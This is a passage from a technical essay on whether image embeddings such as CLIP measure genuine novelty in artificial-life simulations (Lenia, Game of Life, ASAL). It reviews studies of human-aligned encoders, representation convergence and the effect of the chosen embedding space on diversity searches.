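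2. An open-ended system keeps producing innovations or emergence, which lie outside its current model.
3. Sooner or later, therefore, the system changes in ways that the measure can't register.
4. A measure that keeps up has to change as the system does.

Their evidence comes from Stringmol, a system in which short programs, written as strings, bind to one another and run. *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism* describes how the system starts with a hand-written replicator, which binds to another string, copies it one character at a time and cuts the copy loose. Occasional copying errors change, insert or delete a character. Some strings evolve into parasites, which other strings copy but which copy nothing in return, and the replicators evolve defences.

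*Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution* (Channon, Bedau and colleagues, 2024) reports that Stepney and Hickinbotham began with general measures of evolutionary activity and then wrote measures for the particular innovations they found. In *What is a Parasite?*, they also gave mathematical definitions of parasites and hypercycles (rings of replicators in which each helps to copy the next) after observing them in Stringmol. This is good evidence that researchers sometimes need new measures to understand what has evolved, but weaker evidence that a general measure couldn't have detected that something had evolved.

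The third step is weak because a measure can detect something without having a category for it. CLIP produces an embedding for any image, and the embedding of a structure that nobody anticipated may well be far from those of all earlier frames. Hughes and colleagues explicitly disagree with Stepney and Hickinbotham, and the definition Hughes and colleagues give suggests the best reply, which is that a fixed measure doesn't need a fixed model. In that definition, the observer's model keeps changing while its loss and method of learning stay fixed.

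Other candidates for a fixed measure include a procedure by Channon, in the same special issue, for testing whether adaptive novelty and complexity keep growing. *Characterizing open-ended evolution through undecidability mechanisms in random Boolean networks* proposes another, a metric for any dynamical system with discrete states, based on the system's attractors, which are the states or cycles into which it settles.

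However, an observer can only learn from what it receives. If it receives pictures of Stringmol strings, it may never learn that one of them is a parasite, because that depends on what happens when the string binds to another. The reply also doesn't apply to a frozen encoder like CLIP, so the argument is still a good reason, besides the limited room on the sphere, to expect CLIP to miss novelty in the long run. But the argument has no bearing on superficial novelty, since a measure could miss every new kind of organism and still rise whenever the colours changed.

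The argument is also about systems that run indefinitely. Banzhaf and colleagues distinguish theoretical open-endedness, which never stops, from effective open-endedness, which only requires enough innovations or emergence. A fixed encoder might be adequate for a rollout of 2,048 steps even if it would eventually fail. *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025) is similarly practical. It accepts that the definition of open-endedness is still disputed, but presents its search as a step towards open-endedness.

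### Hard cases

For researchers who study behaviour, there is a fairly objective test of whether a change is on the surface. Let g be a transformation of a simulation's state, such as moving everything ten cells to the left, and let Step be the rule that produces the next state. The transformation makes no difference to the behaviour if

$$\mathrm{Step}(g(s)) = g(\mathrm{Step}(s)) \quad \text{for every state } s$$

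In other words, transforming the state and then running the simulation gives the same result as running it first and transforming the outcome.

Any novelty from showing a Lenia creature in a new palette is superficial, because the palette only turns the simulation's numbers into colours and doesn't affect the creature's state or future. But some versions of Lenia have several layers of cells, each with its own colour. In those versions, a change from red to green may mean that one layer has faded while another has grown, so the researcher has to check the numbers to tell whether the creature or only the palette has changed.

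In the Game of Life, whether a glider's new position is genuinely novel can depend on whether the rest of the pattern has moved with it. A glider regains its shape every four steps, one cell farther along a diagonal. If the edges of the grid wrap around, moving the whole pattern passes the test, so a lone glider in a new place counts as the same glider. It also can't raise the score for long. On a 64 × 64 grid sampled every 64 steps, it moves 16 cells diagonally between frames and is back where it started after four, so at most three of the 31 frames after the first can have any novelty. Moving one glider while everything else stays put can fail the test, because it can change whether the glider hits something. People who build computers inside the Game of Life depend on such differences.

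Swapping live and dead cells passes the test for rules that are their own duals, but fails it for the Game of Life. A picture and its negative can therefore count as the same under one rule and different under another, even though CLIP compares the same two images in both cases.

The test conflicts with common sense for two frames of white noise. Most people would call the frames the same, as would an observer who cares only about statistics. But if the frames are starting states for the Game of Life, one may produce a glider and the other may not, and no simple transformation turns one future into the other. Nearly identical embeddings suit checking whether the screen still shows static, but they miss novelty that matters for predicting what comes next.

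Chaotic automata raise a similar problem over time. Their frames keep changing without settling down, but Banzhaf and colleagues count a chaotic trajectory as an end state because the kind of activity is stable. Nothing is novel to an observer who knows the rule and the exact state, since they can predict every frame, or to one who sees only static, since every frame is equally unpredictable. An observer between these extremes can forecast a few steps ahead. For that observer the loss rises with distance into the future, much as it did with the wandering hue, so the automaton can appear open-ended until the forecasts are no better than guesses.

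The clearest risk of missing novelty comes from replicators. In HighLife, a small pattern copies itself, and a picture of eight copies may look like a repetitive texture. In the terms of the 2016 taxonomy, further copies are only variation, because they change the size of a population. The first act of copying is far more important, since it makes heredity possible. But a still image of two identical patterns is the same whether one copied the other or both formed by accident, so no encoder that receives single frames can tell these cases apart, however well it was trained. The measure therefore has to compare whole rollouts, or at least frames together with their history.

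In evolved art, by contrast, a difference in colour can be genuine novelty. On Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing the ones they liked, someone might pick a picture for its colours alone. A blue and a red version of one shape are then two different works, and a large distance between them is correct. If the same two images were frames of a Lenia creature in two palettes, the encoder would give the same distance, but a biologist would consider the difference superficial.

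### If "surface" depends on the purpose

A reader could object to that last case that "superficial" is only a matter of taste, and an example from Banzhaf and colleagues seems to support the objection. They argue that a storm, like a flock of boids, is a large-scale pattern and not a new entity at a higher level. But once a storm meets the legal definition of a hurricane, a government names it and releases reconstruction money. The storm then becomes an entity in the economic system, so whether something new has emerged depends on the point of view.

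The objection is right that no change is superficial for every purpose, but that doesn't make every answer equally good. Hughes and colleagues point out that once the observer is fixed, people can test open-endedness by experiment or prove theorems about it. Likewise, once a researcher has said which outputs count as the same, whether an encoder places them far apart is a matter of fact. Whether a change of colour alters a simulation's future is also a matter of fact, regardless of whether anyone finds the colours interesting.

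Hughes and colleagues also raise the possibility that all reasonable observers would eventually agree. They mention Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that predicts by considering every computer program consistent with the data and giving more weight to shorter ones. But this would at most lead observers to agree about what is predictable. An ideal predictor of pixels would track the wandering hue as closely as the growth of a cell, so someone would still have to choose which differences matter.

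The objection does rule out a novelty score that is valid for all purposes. An encoder gives one distance for each pair of images, so if a biologist and an artist need opposite answers about the same pair, the encoder must be wrong for at least one of them. Kumar and colleagues use CLIP for the subjective part of the measurement, and so adopt whatever standard of sameness CLIP learned from captions without stating their own.

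They do say, however, that they want to find worlds that are "persistently interesting to a human observer", which makes people's judgements of similarity the natural standard for the encoder. They also want to help the field find self-replication and ecosystem-like dynamics, and for that the standard is what the simulation does. The two standards can conflict. With the replicator, an encoder could match human impressions of every frame and still miss the moment when copying began.

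## Whether image embeddings see simulations as people do

No person could watch simulations of all 262,144 Life-like rules, so ASAL needs a substitute for the human observer, and Kumar and colleagues use CLIP. Their argument rests on four premises:

1. Open-endedness is relative to an observer.
2. A system is open-ended for an observer if its outputs remain novel in that observer's own representation of them.
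3. Pretrained encoders represent images much as people do.
4. They also do so for frames from simulations.

If all four are true, a rollout that keeps reaching new parts of CLIP's embedding space also keeps showing people something new, which is what Kumar and colleagues conclude about the rules they found.

Hughes and colleagues' definition supports the claim that open-endedness depends on an observer, but it also requires outputs to be learnable, which distance between embeddings alone doesn't guarantee. The claims about encoders and simulation frames are empirical and need separate evidence, since an encoder could match people's judgments of photographs and still differ from them on pictures of cellular automata.

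"Much as people do" can also mean several things. An encoder might group the same objects as people do, rank pairs of images by similarity in the same order, or give distances in proportion to the differences people perceive. The open-endedness score averages distances, so they need to be close to proportional. An encoder that ranks every pair correctly but exaggerates the large differences can put two rollouts in the wrong order.

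### Encoders and human judgements of similarity

In a study that Kumar and colleagues cite, Zhang and colleagues (2018) compared distances between a network's internal features with people's judgements of which images look alike. Akhtyrchenko, Katsnelson and Ustyuzhanin (2026) report in *Directing Open-Ended Evolution in Artificial Life via Multi-Scale Path Divergence* that the features agreed with people better than PSNR and SSIM did, which are older formulas that compare pixels or small patches. An improvement on these weak baselines doesn't show that the features agree closely with people.

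DreamSim, introduced in 2023, combines three encoders (DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP), which its developers trained further on human similarity judgements, as *Beyond Object-Level Alignment* (2026) describes. ASAL uses CLIP without that extra training, so DreamSim's successes don't necessarily apply to ASAL. *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026) tested DreamSim and CLIP similarity on artificial scenes that people might mistake for the originals. People called two scenes the same more often when the DreamSim distance between them was smaller. CLIP similarity predicted their answers for scenes generated from the places where the viewer had looked, but not for scenes generated from random places.

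Even DreamSim often disagrees with people about which images are alike. In *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026), it picked the same odd one out of three images as people did in 50.5% of cases, compared with 33% for random guessing. LPIPS, the metric from the 2018 study, scored 46.2%, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 62.0%, and a model trained for the task scored 65.0%. The trained model takes a text prompt as well as the images, whereas DreamSim gives each pair of images one fixed distance. People can call two images alike for different reasons, so some of DreamSim's errors may be unavoidable for any single embedding.

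Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) provide the most detailed evidence in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*. They collected human odd-one-out choices at three levels of difference and checked how often various encoders' choices matched the majority's.

| Images in the triplet | Encoders without human tuning | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|
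| From broadly different categories | 36–57% | 62% |
| From within one category | 46–63% | 66% |
| On either side of a category boundary | 70–94% | 89% |

The encoders were good at picking the odd one out of three pictures when the other two showed the same kind of thing. They were much worse when all three things were unrelated, and the weakest encoder barely beat chance. One encoder placed lizards near some plants and fruits because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds. Frames of a simulation rarely belong to named categories, so the encoders' good result on pictures of the same kind of thing is probably the least relevant one here.

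Muttenthaler's team also developed a remedy, AligNet. They first adjusted a large vision model with a linear transformation until it predicted human choices about photographs of objects. They then grouped ImageNet photographs by their embeddings in the adjusted model, drew triplets from the groups, and used the model to estimate which image people would pick out. Finally, they fine-tuned other encoders to reproduce these estimates. On the broadest comparisons, agreement with the majority human choice rose to 66–69%. This is higher than agreement among people, because individuals often depart from the majority. The tuned encoders' uncertainty also correlated with how long people took to answer, at about 0.5, compared with at most 0.18 for the original encoders.

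*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) independently tested nine AligNet encoders. On average, the encoders predicted 57.9% of human triplet choices, up from 48.0% before tuning. This is good evidence that human judgements can improve an encoder, but it also means the untuned versions had much room for improvement.

A high agreement rate still wouldn't show that an encoder works like human vision. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) used known networks to simulate human choices, then fitted many candidate networks to those choices to try to identify the source. Even with millions of triplets, the best-fitting candidate was the true source less than 80% of the time. Different representations can therefore fit the same choices almost equally well but may predict different choices for new images, such as simulation frames.

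### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Kumar and colleagues also appeal to the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to the hypothesis, as neural networks grow and train on more data, their representations converge on a shared representation of the world, whether they learn from images or text. If so, the choice of large encoder would make little difference to a search.

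The main evidence came from a measure called mutual nearest neighbours. For each of n items, list the k closest items in network A and the k closest in network B, then count the overlap:

$$S(A,B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}$$

Here N with superscript A is the set of item i's neighbours in network A, and likewise for B. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pairs of images and captions with k = 10. An image network and a language network agree on this measure if the pictures closest to a given picture also have the captions closest to its caption.

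With so few items, two networks can pick the same neighbour because nothing better is available. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with far larger collections. The share of neighbours that DINOv2 and a language model had in common fell from 13.5% with 1,024 items to 0.8% with 15 million. The two networks still agreed on broad categories, but DINOv2 might match a car with another in the same pose, while the language model might match the car's caption with one for the same model of car.

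That result casts more doubt on agreement between images and text than on ASAL's open-endedness score, which compares images only with other images. Koepke and colleagues found that agreement between two networks of the same type stayed stable as the collections grew. This gives ASAL some support, though they tested web images. The frames of one rollout resemble each other far more closely than randomly sampled web images do, so agreement on broad categories wouldn't help rank the frames.

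Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that several measures of similarity between networks rise with network size even when the representations are unrelated. Wider networks have more dimensions that can match by chance, and deeper ones have more layers to search for the best match. To correct for this, they repeatedly shuffled the items in one network, recalculated the similarity, and counted only the similarity that exceeded these chance results. Most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry then disappeared. The networks still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were.

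*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) extended this finding from close neighbours to the whole collection, using the shortest tree that links all the items. Trees from different networks matched fairly well in which pairs they joined, and better for larger networks, but much less well in the lengths of the links. As shown earlier, the same kind of tree sets a lower limit on a rollout's total novelty, and only the lengths count towards the total. Two encoders could therefore link the same frames and still give different scores.

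The test for matching lengths can be extremely strict, though. If D and D′ are the distances that two networks give for the same pair, after putting both on a common scale, the pair counts with weight

$$w = \exp\!\left(-\frac{|\log D - \log D'|}{\tau}\right)$$

A 10% difference gives a weight of 0.91 when τ = 1, but only 0.00007 when τ = 0.01. The strictest version sets τ at 0.0001. The encoders could show low agreement at that setting and still rank simulations similarly, because many errors of 10% can leave a ranking largely unchanged.

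There is also a mathematical reason not to expect equal distances. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) recounts a 2021 result by Roeder and colleagues that training determines the representations of networks ending in a linear prediction step only up to an invertible linear map. Such a map can stretch some directions more than others without losing information. Suppose that a frame's embedding is (1, 0, 0), and that changing its colour moves it to (1, 0.1, 0) while changing its structure moves it to (1, 0, 0.1). Both changes have a novelty of 0.005. If a second encoder contains the same information but stretches the colour direction by a factor of three, the colour change has a novelty of 0.042, more than eight times that of the structural change, which is still 0.005.

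Even if networks agreed with each other, they could still disagree with people, because networks trained on similar photographs can share errors. The strongest evidence of a connection comes from *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, which found that networks whose features recur more widely in other networks also match people better. Tuning on human judgements increased the overlap with other networks' features in eight of nine encoders. These results suggest some association between shared features and human-like ones, at least for photographs of objects.

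### What a CLIP vector keeps and loses

The ViT-B/32 version of CLIP takes images that are 224 pixels square, so larger simulation frames must first be shrunk, which averages away fine detail. In a 64 × 64 automaton grid drawn at that size, each cell is 3.5 pixels wide.

The encoder then cuts the frame into a seven-by-seven grid of patches, each 32 pixels square. Each patch covers about nine by nine cells of the automaton. A glider in the Game of Life fits in a three-by-three square of cells, about a tenth of one patch and 0.2% of the frame. A linear map turns the 3,072 colour values in each patch into a vector, and the network adds information about the patch's position.

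In the following layers, attention lets the patches exchange information with one another and with one extra vector, the global token. Lu, Kucherenko and colleagues (2026), in *RA-ClipScore*, explain that CLIP's output uses only the global token and discards the 49 patch vectors, which contain the local detail. They cite earlier work that found spatial information in the intermediate layers but little of it in the last one. The final vector therefore has limited room for information about one small structure, because it must also represent everything else in the frame. Large structures may have an advantage. Asperti, Tonetti and colleagues (2025), in *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?*, cite earlier experiments with several objects per image in which CLIP's image encoder favoured larger objects.

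Training affects what the global token encodes. CLIP learned to match web images with captions, and captions rarely describe brightness or fine spatial patterns, as *Beyond Object-Level Alignment* points out. A caption is more likely to name a bird than to locate each spot on its wings. If few captions depend on counts, training does not directly reward the encoder for preserving the number of cells in a colony. Motion is missing altogether, because the encoder receives one frame at a time.

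Surface variation may still affect the embedding. Colour and texture often help to identify objects, and the training rewards CLIP for using them. The architecture also doesn't guarantee that a shifted, recoloured or enlarged picture will have the same vector as the original, so how much the vector changes has to be measured by experiment.

### Colour, texture and missed differences

Eppel, Bismut and Strugatski (2025), in *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested whether CLIP's vectors could match a shape with the same shape in a different colour, texture or orientation. Each question had one shape and three candidates, so guessing would be right a third of the time. The shapes were irregular outlines taken from photographs, and most didn't correspond to any one kind of object.

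| What changed between the matching shapes | Correct matches using CLIP |
|---|---|
| Nothing (white on black) | 100% |
| Orientation only | 98% |
| Plain colours of shape and background | 98% |
| Plain colours and orientation | 76% |
| Textures of shape and background | 48% |
| Textures and orientation | 40% |

People got every question right, and so did a small network trained for the task. The pictures therefore contained enough information to answer the questions, but CLIP's vectors often didn't represent it in a usable way.

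The 98% accuracy under colour changes is encouraging for ASAL, but it shows only that a different shape usually moved the vector farther than a different colour did. Colour could still have moved the vector considerably. In a frozen simulation with a drifting palette, the shapes don't change, so even a small colour effect would make up the entire score. Plain colours and rotation each caused few errors alone, but together they caused an error in about one question out of four. If a Lenia creature turns while its colours change, its embedding might likewise move much farther than either change alone would suggest.

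Changes in texture are the clearer risk. When both textures were changed, CLIP matched the wrong shape more often than the right one. If a simulation renders the same body with a new grain or stripe pattern, the embeddings of the two renderings may be farther apart than those of different bodies.

Sensitivity to colour also depends on how an encoder was trained. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, trained versions of CLIP and DINO with the same architecture on the same ten million images, so the main difference was that CLIP also used captions. They then looked for pairs of images that one encoder placed close together (similarity above 0.8) and the other placed far apart (below 0.5). CLIP tended to match images by object type or by text in them, even when the style differed, while DINO tended to match them by colour and style. This suggests that captions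 make an encoder less sensitive to surface variation, at least when the picture contains a recognisable object.

An embedding that ignores surface detail can miss novelty. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) searched large image collections for pairs with a CLIP similarity above 0.95 but a DINOv2 similarity below 0.6. Such pairs can look plainly different to people. In the open-endedness score, a similarity above 0.95 means a novelty below 0.05, which is about the average that Baid's team obtained in Lenia. A visible change can therefore affect the score no more than an ordinary step between frames does. But the search selected for disagreement between the models, so it doesn't show how common such pairs are.

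A benchmark built from pairs of this kind groups them into nine types, listed in *un²CLIP* (2025), including differences in number, orientation, position, colour and physical structure. Several of these matter in artificial life, where one cell may become two (number) or two creatures may swap places (position). *un²CLIP* improved CLIP's average performance on the benchmark by training it further, so at least some of the weakness comes from how CLIP was trained, not from the size of its vectors.

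Paintings are an intermediate case, because they can look very different from ordinary photographs but still have recognisable subjects. Asperti and colleagues matched 1,521 works from the National Gallery of Art in Washington with short descriptions. ViT-B/32 ranked the right description first for 68% of the works, but the right artistic style first for only 32%. The best CLIP model reached 46% on style, and many of its errors were between related styles, such as Baroque and Rococo. The models also had trouble detecting deformations in AI-generated paintings. Subject matter seems to dominate the vectors, which helps when the superficial variation is in style. But an encoder that has trouble detecting a deformed hand might also miss a small structural change in a simulated organism, especially one that has no name.

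### Why embeddings still do better than pixels

These weaknesses don't make pixels a better choice. Suppose a bright creature on a black background moves far enough that its new position doesn't overlap the old one. No pixel is bright in both frames, so their cosine similarity is 0 and the pixel novelty is 1, the maximum when pixel values can't be negative. Replacing the creature with a different one in the new position would also give 1, so pixel distance can't distinguish movement from transformation when the shapes don't overlap.

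Static also gets high pixel scores, although its frames look much alike to people. Akhtyrchenko and colleagues say they compared simulations through an image encoder because of these two problems. They wanted to know whether two continuations of a simulation led to similar outcomes, even if the same thing happened in a different place or at a different time. They embedded every frame of both continuations, matched each frame to the closest one in the other continuation, and averaged the distances.

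CLIP can help keep translation from counting as novelty because its final vector summarises the whole frame, and because a caption usually fits a picture just as well after the subject has moved. It can help with static because the same caption would fit many different samples of noise. This tolerance also explains some missed novelty. With an encoder that largely ignores position, a lone glider won't count as novel for crossing the grid, but an arrangement of gliders that makes a working circuit may not count as novel either.

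Kumar and colleagues compared CLIP, DINOv2 and pixels as the basis for illumination in Lenia and Boids, and found that both encoders gave more human-like diversity than pixels did. They judged this by looking at the resulting pictures and didn't measure independent viewers' judgements. The advantage over pixels is plausible for the reasons above, but the comparison doesn't show how closely either encoder matches people's judgements of diversity.

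### Frames unlike the training images

The similarity studies mostly used photographs and other pictures of recognisable scenes, so they don't directly support the claim about simulation frames. Akhtyrchenko and colleagues warn that images from artificial life can lie outside the range an encoder was trained on, "especially cellular automata or sparse particle systems". Distances may then be noisier or depend on visual features that have little to do with how the simulation works. They therefore treat embedding distance as a rough proxy for a difference in outcome, and don't use it to define or optimise their own measure of complexity.

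The shape experiment indirectly supports the warning. Eppel and colleagues repeated it with outlines of recognisable things such as people, cars and cats. When colour and orientation changed, CLIP matched 83% of these correctly, compared with 76% of the irregular shapes. When texture and orientation changed, the figures were 46% and 40%. The irregular shapes were also more complex, which may explain part of the gap. Still, patterns in Lenia or the Game of Life usually resemble the irregular shapes more than the recognisable outlines.

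There are still reasons to expect some agreement between image embeddings and people. Many Lenia patterns look like cells under a microscope, and web images include photographs of cells. When Kumar and colleagues arranged their Lenia patterns by CLIP similarity, patterns of similar colour and shape ended up together. The embeddings therefore aren't arbitrary for such frames, but colour helped determine the arrangement, which is a concern if the same creature can appear in different colours.

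The closest test with human-made comparisons comes from Picbreeder, whose abstract images are also unlike ordinary photographs. In *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) replaced the website's human users with AI models and measured the variety of the images they produced. Kumar also co-wrote this paper, but the team used an encoder tuned with AligNet instead of CLIP. They picked 100 widely separated images as centres and measured the largest distance from any image to its nearest centre. A larger distance means the archive is more spread out.

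The human archive scored 0.681 on the visual measure, higher than any AI archive, which fits Earle and colleagues' impression that it was more varied. But an archive made by random choices scored 0.612, almost the same as the default AI system's 0.614. People might consider the AI images more meaningful than the random ones, and the AI images did score higher on a separate measure of recognisable objects. The visual measure may therefore not separate meaningful variety from random variety. Earle and colleagues call for user studies to calibrate measures of this kind.

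A simple, direct test would be to show people three frames from Lenia, Particle Life or a cellular automaton, ask which is the odd one out, and compare their answers with the distances from CLIP, DINOv2 and an AligNet encoder. The triplets should include frames from the same rollout as well as from different simulations, because the open-endedness score depends on differences within a rollout. Each encoder's agreement with people should be compared with how often people agree with each other. If people often disagreed about cellular automata, there would be no single human judgement for an encoder to match.

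### A control for surface variation

Human judgements would test the encoder against one standard of sameness. To measure inflation of the score by surface variation, a researcher can instead alter frames in ways that are known not to matter. Let f(x) be the unit-length embedding of frame x, and let g be a surface transformation, such as a shift in hue. The average distance due to that transformation is

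$$s_g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(1-f(x_i)\cdot f(g(x_i))\Big)$$

Comparing this number with the scores in published work would show whether surface variation is large enough to matter. The main transformations to try are:

- **Hue shifts.** Redraw the same states in different palettes.
- **Translations.** Move the whole pattern on a grid whose edges wrap around.
- **Rescaling.** Enlarge or shrink the picture without changing the simulation.
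- **New random seeds.** Run the same rule again from other random starts, or with other random events during the run.

New seeds need more care than the others, because they can change what happens in the simulation. Akhtyrchenko and colleagues ran Flow-Lenia, a version of Lenia with random mutations, several times from the same state. Changing only the random events soon made the runs diverge about as much as changing the rule did. If CLIP distances behave the same way, a large distance between two single runs is weak evidence that their rules differ. A researcher would have to run each rule with many seeds and check whether runs of different rules are farther apart than runs of the same rule.

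For the other transformations, a useful extra test is to freeze a simulation and draw its state in 32 palettes. Scoring these pictures as a rollout measures only superficial novelty. Because the order of frames affects the score, the researcher should report scores for both a gradual drift and random jumps between colours. The same procedure works for positions and sizes.

Starting from the prompt "an extraterrestrial life", Baid and colleagues' method produced Lenia simulations with an average score of 0.0575. Across their runs, the final simulation scored on average 0.009 higher than the first, which they interpret as an increase in diversity. A surface change that turned an embedding by only 7.7° would produce a distance of 0.009. Combined at right angles with a structural change whose novelty was 0.049, it would bring the total novelty to about 0.058. A modest sensitivity to colour could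 therefore account for the entire gain, though nobody has shown that it did.

A small s_g wouldn't be enough to validate the encoder. An encoder that gave every frame nearly the same vector would also have a small s_g, but it would miss real changes along with superficial ones. The control therefore also needs to compare the recoloured, shifted and resized copies with pairs that differ in ways that matter, such as one cell and two cells, or a stable creature and one that is breaking apart.

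Nobody appears to have published this control for artificial-life frames. The nearest equivalent is *Frozen Scenes, Shifting Winners* (2026), which kept computer-generated 3D scenes fixed and varied how they were rendered. Moving the camera from above to eye level changed CLIP's image-prompt match scores by 21–39%. Resolution and focal length each changed them by roughly 7–20%, and the background by about 10%. Some of these settings also change what a person can see, so not all of the effect is an error.

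Those percentages can't be converted directly into novelty, because they describe the similarity between an image and a text. Suppose a prompt and an image have a cosine similarity of 0.3, and a new camera angle reduces it by 39%. The angle between the text and image embeddings grows by about 7°, so the image's embedding must have moved by at least that much, which gives a cosine distance of at least 0.007. The true distance could be far larger, since an embedding can move a long way while staying equally similar to the text. Measuring it requires comparing the two images directly.

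## How the choice of embedding changes what counts as new

In a search for one open-ended simulation, a surface change can raise the score. In illumination, ASAL's search for a varied set of simulations, it can decide whether a simulation survives at all. Kumar and colleagues define the best set as

$$\{\theta_0^*,\dots,\theta_n^*\} = \arg\min_{\theta_0,\dots,\theta_n}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta,T}\Big[\max_{\theta'\neq\theta} \big\langle \mathrm{VLM}_{\mathrm{img}}(\mathrm{RS}^{T}(\theta)),\, \mathrm{VLM}_{\mathrm{img}}(\mathrm{RS}^{T}(\theta')) \big\rangle\Big]$$

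The symbols mean the same as in the open-endedness score, but the comparison is now between simulations. For each simulation θ, the computer finds the most similar other simulation in the set, θ′. The best set has the lowest average of these similarities.

There are far too many possible sets to try them all, so Kumar and colleagues use a genetic algorithm. It starts with a population of 8,192 identical simulations. In each round, it picks 32 parents at random, adds a slightly altered copy of each, and then removes the least novel member 32 times. Over 100,000 rounds, it tries 3.2 million altered copies. The least novel member is the one with the smallest average distance to its two nearest neighbours. Using only one neighbour wouldn't identify a single member to remove, because the two members of the closest pair are each other's nearest neighbour and always tie.

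A simulation risks being removed only if the encoder places others near it. Two creatures that behave in completely different ways compete with each other to survive if their embeddings are close, while two copies of the same creature can both survive if a change of colour moves their embeddings far enough apart. New simulations are made from the survivors, so the encoder also influences which simulations the search tries next.

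### Four simulations in two spaces

Suppose four simulations end as a blue disc, a red disc, a purple rod and a purple ring, and the population has room for only two. One encoder responds almost entirely to colour, and another almost entirely to shape. As in the earlier toy example, each encoder places every image at some angle on a circle.

| Simulation | Angle in the colour-sensitive space | Angle in the shape-sensitive space |
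|---|---|---|
| Blue disc | 0° | 30° |
| Red disc | 60° | 32° |
| Purple rod | 30° | 0° |
| Purple ring | 32° | 60° |

In the colour-sensitive space, the rod and the ring are 2° apart. The ring is also slightly closer to the red disc than the rod is to either disc, so the algorithm removes the ring first. It then removes the rod, which is halfway between the two discs, and keeps the blue disc and the red disc. In the shape-sensitive space, the two discs are the near-duplicates. The algorithm removes both of them by the same steps and keeps the rod and the ring. The two searches therefore start with the same four simulations but keep different pairs.

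Each result scores very well in the embedding used to search for it. The two discs are 60° apart in the colour-sensitive space, so each is 1 − cos 60° = 0.5 from its nearest neighbour. In the shape-sensitive space they are only 2° apart, a distance of 0.0006. The values are reversed for the rod and the ring. A researcher who looked only at the score each search was trying to improve would not notice that each pair is nearly identical in the other space.

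### CLIP, DINOv2 and pixels in ASAL

Kumar and colleagues remark that the choice of pretrained model seems not to matter much. They base this on illumination runs in Lenia and Boids that differed only in the encoder. Both CLIP and DINOv2 looked better than pixels, and they judged CLIP slightly better than DINOv2.

They judged the pictures by eye, without diversity scores. Their impression is reasonable evidence that the CLIP and DINOv2 collections both look varied, but weak evidence that the two collections contain the same things. Someone who saw the two discs and then the rod and the ring might well call both pairs varied, even though they contain different shapes.

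The collections may differ, because DINO responded to colour more than CLIP did in the comparison by Liu and colleagues. If DINOv2 does too, its collection will contain more recoloured versions of one body than CLIP's.

Scoring every collection with every encoder would test this with little compute. For each substrate, this would give nine diversity scores, because the CLIP, DINOv2 and pixel collections would each be measured in all three spaces. The choice of encoder would matter little if the CLIP collection scored almost as well under DINOv2 as DINOv2's own collection did, and vice versa. The test would need several runs with each encoder, since two CLIP searches with different random seeds won't find exactly the same creatures.

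The conclusion can apply only to large encoders trained on web images, because the poor results with pixels show that the choice of space does matter. The comparison also covered only illumination. For the open-endedness search through the Life-like rules, Kumar and colleagues used CLIP and pixels but not DINOv2.

### Earlier comparisons in Lenia

Five years before ASAL, Reinke, Etcheverry and Oudeyer measured how the choice of space affects a search in Lenia. In *Intrinsically Motivated Discovery of Diverse Patterns in Self-Organizing Systems*, they ran the same algorithm with several spaces. The algorithm picks a random point in the space as a goal, finds the past run that ended closest to it, alters that run's parameters and tries again. Each search had 5,000 runs, the first 1,000 with random parameters, and the team repeated every search ten times. They looked only at each run's pattern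 after 200 steps.

One space consisted of five hand-defined features: total activity, number of active cells, density, asymmetry and how strongly the activity gathers around the centre. Two other spaces came from autoencoders that compress a pattern into eight numbers. The team trained one in advance on 558 patterns, half of them creatures that Chan had identified by hand, and trained the other during the search on the patterns found so far. A fourth space came from a network with random weights.

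The choice of space determined what each search was good at finding. Reinke and colleagues sorted the results into "animals", which form a single finite body, and "non-animals", which usually spread over the whole grid. The search using hand-defined features found as much variety among non-animals as the searches using autoencoders, but less among animals. The search using a random network did no better than choosing parameters at random. The autoencoders probably had an advantage over hand-defined features only among animals because eight numbers are enough to record a pattern's overall form but not its texture, and animals differ mainly in form.

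To compare the searches, however, the team needed another space in which to count the different patterns. They built a 13-dimensional one by joining the five hand-defined features to eight learned by another autoencoder, which they trained on patterns from all the searches. Each main type of search was therefore judged partly by the kind of features it used, and most of the dimensions were learned. This weakens the ranking of hand-defined against learned features more than it weakens the finding that the choice of space matters.

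### Whether diversity in one space carries over to another

Etcheverry, Moulin-Frier and Oudeyer (2020), in *Hierarchically Organized Latent Modules for Exploratory Search in Morphogenetic Systems*, tested how measured diversity depends on the choice of embedding. They built five eight-dimensional spaces for Lenia patterns, ran a search in each, and measured the diversity of every search's results in all five.

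Three of the spaces use hand-designed formulas. Spectrum-Fourier describes texture by measuring how much detail a pattern has at each scale. Elliptical-Fourier describes the pattern's outline as a sum of 25 ellipses, adjusted so that size, rotation and position make no difference. Lenia-Statistics combines 17 measures of how much activity there is and how it is distributed. The other two come from autoencoders: BetaVAE, trained on whole images, and Patch-BetaVAE, trained on small crops around each pattern's centre of activity.

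As before, each search had 5,000 runs and ten repetitions. To measure diversity, Etcheverry and colleagues divided each of the eight dimensions into 20 intervals, giving 25.6 billion bins, and counted the bins that contained at least one pattern. Each search reached high diversity in its own space and did poorly in all the others. Their chart scales diversity in each space to that of the best search there, so the result concerns relative diversity.

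The texture space produced a clear case of superficial novelty. Etcheverry and colleagues designed it to describe textures in general, but the search in that space found only vertical stripes of many widths. The formula measures the scale of the detail and largely ignores its direction. The search could probably reach new bins just by changing the width of the stripes, without finding spots, spirals or any other pattern.

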